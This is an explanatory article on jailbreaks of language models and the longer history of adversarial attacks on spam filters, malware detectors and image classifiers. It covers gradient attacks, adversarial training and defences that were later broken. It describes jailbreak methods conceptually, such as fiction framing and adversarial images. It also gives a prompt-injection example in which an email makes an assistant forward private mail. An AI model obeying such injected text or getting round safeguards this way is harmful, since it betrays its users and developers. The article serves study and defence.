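# Jailbreaks of language models and the history of adversarial attacks on learned systems

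## What a jailbreak is and what was discovered in 2014

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, or the system around it, give help that its developer built it to withhold. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb but does so when the user rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, the rewritten request is a jailbreak. The word comes from mobile phone owners, who used it for removing a manufacturer's restrictions from their phones.

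Jailbreaks belong to an older and wider class of attacks on learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters and image classifiers are also learned systems. Histories of these attacks often start in 2014, with the discovery of a weakness in image classifiers rather than of jailbreaks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misname what the photograph showed. The paper circulated as a preprint in December 2013, but surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) date the discovery to 2014. "Jailbreak" became a word for attacks on language models only in late 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.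 In March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a press account that still explained the term to its readers.

### How a network learns, and how an attacker turns the method round

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each label. At the start of training, its answers are arbitrary because its parameters are.

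Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gives "panda" a probability of 90% for a picture of a panda, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives 10%, the loss is about 2.3. The next ingredient is the gradient, a list of slopes: for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, takes more pictures, and repeats. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round of training is

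new θ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

An attacker can run the same calculation on the other variable. The parameters now stay fixed, and the slopes describe how the loss would change with each pixel of the input x. The attacker moves the pixels in the direction that makes the loss larger:

new x = x + ε · ∂L/∂x

where ε keeps the change small. The product is an *adversarial example*, an input altered on purpose so that a learned system gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration: two pictures of a panda that look identical to the eye, one of which the network labels correctly and the other not. Random speckle of the same strength rarely has this effect. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in small pockets that random sampling around a picture would hardly ever hit, but that a directed search finds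 easily.

### How a language model writes, and why it refuses

A language model is a network that predicts text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T to a prompt x as a product of these single steps:

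p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

The procedure has no separate step in which the program decides whether to answer. A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other, and it appears when the opening words of a refusal are the likely next tokens. Early tokens also affect later ones. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that once a chatbot had begun its reply with harmful words, it went on producing harmful text with no further effort from the attacker.

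Developers make refusals likely by training a model in stages. They first pre-train it on huge amounts of internet text, after which it can continue almost any passage, including toxic ones. They then fine-tune it on example answers written by people, so that it responds to instructions. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Safety training* is the part of these last two stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

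This stage of training leaves most of what the model learned in pre-training in place. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, therefore describes attackers who target this stage as trying to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities.

### What the attacker knows

The pixel calculation above required access to the model's parameters, because nobody can compute the slopes directly without them. An attack made with such access is a *white-box attack*. For example, someone could compute gradients at home on an open-weight model, which is a model whose parameters anyone can download and run. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as when a member of the public types into a chatbot's web page. Zhang and colleagues, however, reserve "black-box" for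 attackers who get no information from the target at all, and put those who can query it in a middle category, "grey-box".

The distinction between the two matters less than it seems to because attacks often *transfer*, meaning that an attack made on one model also works on another. An altered photograph that fools one classifier may also fool a second one trained on different photographs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. Transfer also weakens the protection a company gets from keeping its model's parameters secret. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, an attacker can train a substitute model, build a white-box attack on it, and then try the result on the real target. With language models, the attacker can skip the training and use an open-weight model as the substitute.

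An *adaptive attack* is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. If a developer adds a filter that blocks gibberish prompts, an adaptive attacker searches only for prompts that read as ordinary prose. A fixed collection of old attacks can't be adjusted in this way, so a defence that stops all of them may not have been tested against any attack designed to get past it.

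### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which it gets a compliant answer. If they try it on 100 such requests and the model complies with 65, the rate is 65%. A judge decides which answers count as compliant. The judge can be a person, a simple search for telltale phrases, or another language model.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare these rates when they should not. Two studies may use different harmful requests, different judges, or different rules for adding up the results. The rules for adding up results can change the rate greatly. For example, an attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% if the experimenters try it once per request. If they try it twenty times per request and count any success,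 and the tries are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Judges also make errors, and Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as judges did only slightly better than guessing. A rate is therefore most informative when compared with another rate from the same experiment, and a gap of a few points between two separate papers means very little.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

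People often confuse jailbreaks with *prompt injection*, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. The simplest way to tell them apart is by who is attacking. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards to get something the developer decided not to provide. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. The user is honest and is usually the victim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles someone's email. An outsider sends a message containing text addressed to the assistant, which treats the text as an instruction and forwards private mail to the outsider.

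Prompt injection is possible because language models receive instructions and data through a single channel, as one stream of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the decades-old flaw that lets attackers insert database commands through a web form. A jailbreak does not depend on the model confusing data with instructions, and it can succeed even when the model has correctly identified who is speaking and what that person wants. A jailbreaker also has no reason to hide the text, while injected instructions may have to escape the notice of the person whose assistant reads them.

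Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice. An attacker can plant a jailbreak inside a web page, and some authors use "direct prompt injection" for a user who overrides the instructions of the company running a chatbot. When NIST published the January 2024 edition of its classification, Willison objected that it made jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack". People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak, because that depends on what the developer meant to withhold. In June 2026 the security specialist Katie Moussouris argued that a supposed jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was an ordinary request to fix faulty code.

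### Why the two problems count as one

Researchers put a photograph with altered pixels and a bomb recipe disguised as fiction in the same field, though the two don't look much alike. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) goes further, calling attacks on language models "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that the field had studied for a decade. The case for this is that both kinds of attack have the same structure. Training fits a system to examples, the system does well on similar inputs, and an opponent then looks for an input on which it does badly.

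In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used adversarial images to jailbreak open-source chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. They altered the pictures with methods already used against image classifiers. The chatbots behaved as their safety training intended when given an ordinary picture, but produced abusive text when given an altered one. This showed that at least some chatbots had the weakness found earlier in image classifiers.

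Attacks on chatbots differ from attacks on image classifiers in several ways, as Schwinn and colleagues explain. A photograph has a correct label, so it is clear whether an attack worked, and researchers can require the altered picture to stay within a fixed distance of the original. For a chatbot, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and the attacker may write anything at any length. Gradients are also a much poorer guide to changing text, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a token can only be swapped for another token. In image research, as Nasr and colleagues recount, algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far better than any person could, but skilled people have routinely beaten algorithms at attacking language models.

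These differences leave the defender of a chatbot no better off than the defender of an image classifier, because the attacker has more freedom and the defender has a vaguer goal. Nicholas Carlini made this point in a remark that Willison recorded in September 2024. He said that image researchers had one simple objective and wrote thousands of papers in ten years, but made very limited progress. "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time," he told his audience. The differences do affect the evidence about defences, because if the automatic attacks are weak, their failure shows little about how strong a defence is.

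### When a remedy counts as reliable

The obvious remedy for a weakness left by training is more or better training. A *training-only remedy* is a defence that lies wholly in how the developer trained the model. Examples are safety training and adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model and trains it to withstand those attacks. The term excludes filters on what users send, limits on who may use the model, and staff who watch for misuse. It also excludes safeguard classifiers, which read requests or answers and block the harmful ones. These are learned systems too, but they are usually smaller and are separate from the model they protect.

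It matters to developers which kind they rely on, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out the filters, so that only the training remains. Vassilev and colleagues note that such a person can also fine-tune the refusals away. For models that companies host themselves, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that current techniques for training models to reject harmful queries "are not robust enough". They instead built monitors to run alongside Gemini, Google's main language model.

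According to Nasr and colleagues, a defence is considered robust in computer security if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. The attackers are allowed to know the design, a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. By this standard, a defence of a learned system that relies only on training is established when independent attackers who know how it works have tried to break it and failed.

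Each part of that standard guards against a known mistake. Carlini and colleagues ran the best text attacks of early 2023 on three models. The stronger attack made GPT-2 produce toxic words in up to 84% of trials and LLaMA in up to 61%. Neither model had safety training. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot that did, the attack succeeded in at most 8% of trials. This low figure reflected the weakness of the attack and could not show that safety training worked. The researchers found that the attacks also failed in cases where they knew for certain that a successful input existed. It matters just as much that attackers are independent and know the defence's design. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

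Most real attackers have neither the design documents nor a cluster of processors, but they can use leaked designs, attacks developed on other models, and jailbreaks that other people post. A defense that meets the standard also isn't proven secure, because the attempts to break it may have failed only for now, and a cleverer attacker could succeed next year.

A defence can be worth having even if it does little against adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks, but Google still deployed the monitors.

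## Spam filters and image classifiers, 2004 to 2014

Spammers were attacking learned systems about ten years before researchers altered photographs to fool neural networks. By the early 2000s, many email programs had filters that learned from examples which words are typical of spam. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Each word in a new message then raises or lowers a score:

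score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds log 4, or about 1.4, to a message's score, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement as it is and add enough words common in legitimate mail to bring the score below the threshold.

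### Good words in bad mail

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer incurs a penalty for every change to a message and gains if the message gets through, so the best strategy is the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold. The researchers simulated this with 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

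Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities. A message that barely looks legitimate and contains the words a spammer would choose therefore becomes suspicious. The filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 164 when the spammer replaced words with synonyms.

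However, this was not an adaptive attack, because the simulated spammer knew everything about the old filter but did not know that a new one had replaced it. The researchers also let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns. The new kind of filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the contest never stabilized. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next. The spammer then stopped using them, and a round later they were useful to the spammer again.

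Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well spammers could evade a filter without knowing them. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already padded so much mail with them. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100. Words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked better, and with the right source of text, fewer than 150 were enough for either filter. If the spammer could also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough.

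Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported to the security trade that adding random or common words to spam had been ineffective against naive Bayes filters. This finding is a fair account of uninformed guessing, but it doesn't apply to a spammer who chooses words well or can test them.

Lowd and Meek's second filter used maximum entropy, which learns the word weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. It let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms. But it also gave some words much larger weights, so a spammer who found those words could use each one to greater effect. Spammers who had to guess still found naive Bayes somewhat easier to beat. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Retraining the filter often, with extra weight on the newest mail, looked promising in early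 tests, but it helps only after some of the altered spam has arrived.

### Following the slope

These spam filters are linear, meaning that each word has one fixed weight, whatever else the message contains. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, would be harder to evade. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They could not prove why, but suspected that the detector's complicated mathematics hid the important features from an attacker. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) explain that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov later showed, with a better attack, that nonlinear detectors were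 vulnerable too.

The better attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which appeared in 2013. With x⁰ for the original malicious file and g for the detector's score, which is positive for files it considers malicious, they looked for an altered file x that would

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can afford to change. The attack program computes the slope of the score, takes a small step downhill, pulls x back if it has strayed too far from the original, and repeats. This works for any classifier whose score varies smoothly, including neural networks.

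Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits, altering a "3" until a linear classifier read it as a "7". They then attacked detectors that judge a PDF file by how often each of about 100 keywords appears in its structure. Removing content can break a file, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. They set a linear detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, and found that 5 to 10 added keywords almost always got a malicious file past it. Attackers who couldn't see how the detector worked did nearly as well. They trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector, and developed their attack on the substitute before using it on the real one.

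Neural networks seemed much more resistant at first. For most malicious files, the network's score was almost flat, so the slope gave the program no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards files for resembling known harmless ones:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here x₁ … xₙ are harmless files, k is large when x is close to one of them, h sets how near x must be to count as close, and λ sets how much resemblance matters. With this term, the attack evaded the neural networks far more often, so the flat score had blocked only one way of searching.

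### The argument over who was first

Biggio and Roli object to histories that start in 2014. They trace research on attacks against learned systems to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, and mention earlier work on fake fingerprints that fooled biometric scanners. By 2006 other researchers had drawn up a general classification of attacks, and in 2007 the field had a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. In their view, researchers who arrived after 2014 rediscovered several techniques that security specialists already knew, including substitute models and attacks that follow the gradient in many small steps.

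As lead author of the 2013 paper, Biggio has a stake in which work came first, but the dates support him. His paper preceded the December 2013 preprint by Szegedy and colleagues, and it contained gradient attacks, altered digits and a form of transfer. Biggio and Roli call the two papers parallel discoveries. Biggio's group wanted to know how criminals might evade malware detectors, while Szegedy's group wanted to understand what image classifiers had learned. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected it to affect the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

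This difference in purpose led to different ideas of what an adversarial example is. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that the change to the input should be as small as possible. A spammer wants the filter to be confidently wrong and doesn't care whether the message looks altered, as long as people can still read it. They recommend testing a classifier against attacks of increasing strength and plotting how its accuracy falls. The smallest successful change shows how unstable a classifier is, but gives only one point on that curve.

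Attacks on learned systems therefore began before 2014. That year better marks the discovery that leading image classifiers fail on changes nobody can see. The spam research gave little reason to expect this, since any reader would notice twenty unrelated words added to an advertisement.

### The smallest change to a picture

Szegedy and colleagues started from a picture x that the network labelled correctly, and chose a wrong label l. They wanted the closest picture x′ that the network would label l. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the problem as

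minimise ‖x − x′‖², such that the network labels x′ as l and every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1

where ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. This is hard to solve directly, partly because a label changes abruptly from one value to another and gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement about the label with the loss, which changes smoothly:

minimise c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

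The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability. A large c keeps the picture close to the original, and a small c puts more weight on getting the wrong label. The program tries different values of c to find the closest picture that fools the network. It relies on L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses slopes and estimates how they change. The result is not guaranteed to be the closest possible picture, so a smaller change may also work.

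The researchers tried this on three kinds of network. The smallest were digit classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The second was AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection. The third, QuocNet, had about a billion parameters and was trained on about ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. In all three kinds, they found a close adversarial example for every picture they tried.

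"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured the size of a change as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. For digit classifiers with two hidden layers, the average change was about 0.06. For AlexNet, it averaged about 0.0065 over 64 photographs, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. In the printed examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, including one of a school bus. Random noise had to be far stronger to cause as many errors. Digits with noise of size 1 were hardly readable to a person, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right.

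To study transfer, Szegedy and colleagues first trained several digit classifiers of different designs on the same data. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units about 20% of the time, but fooled a network of a quite different design less than 3% of the time. They also split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, while random noise of about the same size caused errors 2.4% of the time. When they enlarged the adversarial changes to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

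Transfer between networks with no training pictures in common thus occurred but was unreliable, and it depended greatly on the size of the change. One likely reason is that the smallest successful change barely moves a picture across the first network's boundary between two labels, so the picture stays on the correct side if the second network's boundary is slightly further away. This supports Biggio and Roli's point that an attacker has little reason to prefer the smallest change.

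In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues carried out the first adversarial training of a neural network. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed them into the training data. A small digit classifier trained this way misread fewer than 1.2% of unaltered test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network with a standard penalty on large weights. These figures do not show how well the network resisted attack. Each adversarial example took a long optimisation to make, so the method was too slow for wider use.

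### Many small changes in the same direction

Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets, and early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

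score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

ε · m · n

Each input can change only by a fixed amount, but the combined effect on the score grows with the number of inputs. If 1,000 inputs each shift by 0.01 and the weights average 0.5 in size, the score can move by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. In a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, this could raise the probability of a label from 12% to 95%.

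The same calculation shows why random noise has little effect on the score. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel. When all the weights are 0.5 in size, the score typically changes by about 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or 0.16. The attacker's changes to each input are no larger than the noise, but they move the score about thirty times as far because they all push it in the direction the attacker wants.

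Deep networks are not linear as a whole. However, designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear pieces, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a change designed for a linear model should therefore damage a deep network too. They proposed the *fast gradient sign method*, in which the change η to a picture is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the parameters, x the picture and y its correct label. ∇ₓ J is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method needs one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

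With ε set to 0.25, this single step made a simple linear classifier misread 99.9% of MNIST digits. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People could still read the digits easily. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

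The success of such a crude method suggested that adversarial examples were not confined to tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a picture steadily further in the chosen direction and found that it stayed misclassified over a wide range, so the direction mattered much more than the exact point. This also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in another. To test this, they gave a linear classifier adversarial examples made for the maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

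By contrast, an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned, misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. This fits the linear explanation, since RBF networks are strongly nonlinear. They generalise poorly, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trouble training deeper versions. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time, and the researchers conceded that linearity did not account for every mistake that transfers between models.

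### Training on the attack

The fast method made adversarial training affordable. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with an average of two losses, one for the original picture and one for its altered version:

new loss = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, which weighted both equally. The training program made new adversarial examples as the parameters changed, so the network always trained on attacks against its current version.

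Without this training, the maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. With it, a larger version of the network misclassified 17.9%. The training also reduced the original network's error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and the larger version averaged 0.78%. Training on digits altered by random noise of the same size left the error rate on adversarial examples at 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from the direction of the adversarial changes rather than from training on altered pictures in general.

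This was the first large measured gain from a remedy that changed only the training, but it had limits. When the trained network misread an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The more important limit was that the researchers trained and tested the network with the same one-step attack. They computed the test attacks on the trained network itself, which gave the attacker full access, but an attacker with that access could also take many steps or use L-BFGS. The fall to 17.9% shows that a network can learn to withstand a particular attack, but not that it can resist stronger ones. Resistance to stronger attacks became the central problem for later adversarial training of image models.

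### Patterns that people do not see

Linearity explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not why networks give weight to faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, although people don't notice them. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with very small changes.

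They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In the simplest case there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it points to the correct label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the permitted limits:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

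A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Furriness would probably survive a tiny change to each pixel, but a faint texture might not.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and picked a random target category for each. They altered each picture slightly until a trained network gave it the target label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that plainly showed a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

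Some of this success might have come from visible content, because a small change can slightly strengthen visible features of the target category. Gabriel Goh, another researcher, measured this effect and found it small. A stricter version of the experiment largely removes the concern by giving every picture of one category the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled cats. A network that relied on visible features would then call a real dog a cat, but the network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

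In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild each picture so that it kept mainly the features this network relied on. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures by the ordinary method, without attacks. It resisted adversarial examples much better than a network trained the same way on the original pictures, so the vulnerability must have come at least partly from the data.

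These experiments are the main evidence that separates the two explanations. Networks of several designs learned to recognise real photographs by training on the adversarially changed, mislabelled pictures. This should not happen if adversarial changes exploit only the way a network adds up its inputs. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, which supports the view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile patterns.

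The evidence is consistent with linearity playing a role. In a linear classifier, the most harmful change follows the signs of the weights, and the weights reflect which inputs helped to predict the label in training. The same change can therefore exploit both the way small effects add up and a useful pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested that networks share weaknesses because they learn similar weights that work on new data. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a small change has a large effect, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why the network was sensitive to that change.

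Useful patterns do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these have another cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are, reporting that they help networks trained on labelled pictures but help much less under methods that learn without labels. The patterns are also not always invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments with two kinds of adversarial image in which people agreed with the machine's label at rates well above chance.

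Which explanation is right affects what developers should try. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped for better training methods that could handle less linear networks. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a less linear network would still learn fragile patterns from ordinary data as long as they improved its accuracy, so developers have to discourage this explicitly. Adversarial training does so by removing the benefit of any pattern that the simulated attacker can reverse. It can also lower accuracy, because the network stops using some patterns that work on ordinary pictures, although Ilyas and colleagues describe cases in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

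## Defences for image classifiers and how they were broken, 2015 to 2020

Goodfellow and colleagues had tested their adversarially trained network only with the one-step attack they had trained it on. Over the next five years, other researchers proposed dozens of defences for image classifiers, many with far better reported results. In four studies between 2016 and 2020, small groups of attackers retested 33 of these defences and fully or partly broke 31.

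### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, changed how a classifier learns its labels. The last step of a classifier turns a score z for each label into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In defensive distillation, the developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100. The temperature, T, is normally 1, and raising it makes the network's output probabilities more even. The first network then labels the training pictures with probabilities, for example 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". The developer trains a second network of the same size on those labels, also at the high temperature, and sets T back to 1 when the network goes into use.

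Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's output to change more smoothly around each picture, making the network harder to attack. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The gradients available to an attacker shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

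That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, appeared at a leading security conference in 2017. Its attacks succeeded on every digit and photograph tested.

The longer paper also explained why the earlier attacks had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Suppose an ordinary network scores the correct label 5 points above its nearest rival, which gives the rival a probability of about 0.7%. In the distilled network the gap is 500 points, and the rival's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit number cannot hold a value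 that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, which leaves the attack program with no direction to follow.

An attacker can avoid this by following the slope of the scores instead of the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues had found that attacks succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but temperature made no difference to how much of the picture the new attack had to change. Carlini and Wagner also got past the defence by transfer, using pictures that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they had corrected for the large scores. Papernot and McDaniel's extra test was therefore accurate, but it relied on an attack that was weak against this defence for some reason other than the large scores.

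### Ten ways to spot an altered picture

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. Some used a second neural network as the detector, and others tested for statistical differences between altered and ordinary pictures.

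Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know that a detector was present. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could evade all ten. Against that attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

One method gave a digit classifier an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained it to use that label for altered digits. It caught 98.5% of new adversarial examples made for the original network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network itself, trying to make it label each altered picture as a wrong digit they had chosen. They succeeded every time, with changes that were on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool the original network. The method's designers had not claimed that it worked on photographs. When Carlini and Wagner tried it on CIFAR-10,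 it caught 70% of altered pictures but also rejected 40% of ordinary ones.

The detectors picked up traces left by particular attacks. Their designers mistook these for general properties of adversarial examples, but an attacker who knew about the traces could search for examples without them.

### Why a hidden gradient looks like strength

The gradient is only one way to find adversarial examples, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of them. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct label falls steadily as a certain pixel gets brighter, and a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The score now falls in steps. The slope between steps is zero, so an attack that follows the slope stops immediately. But raising the pixel from 0.64 to 0.66 still lowers the score, because the rounded value changes from 0.6 to 0.7.

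*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Because the paper covered all nine, Athalye and colleagues could not have picked out the weak ones. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning gradients that the design of the defence makes useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

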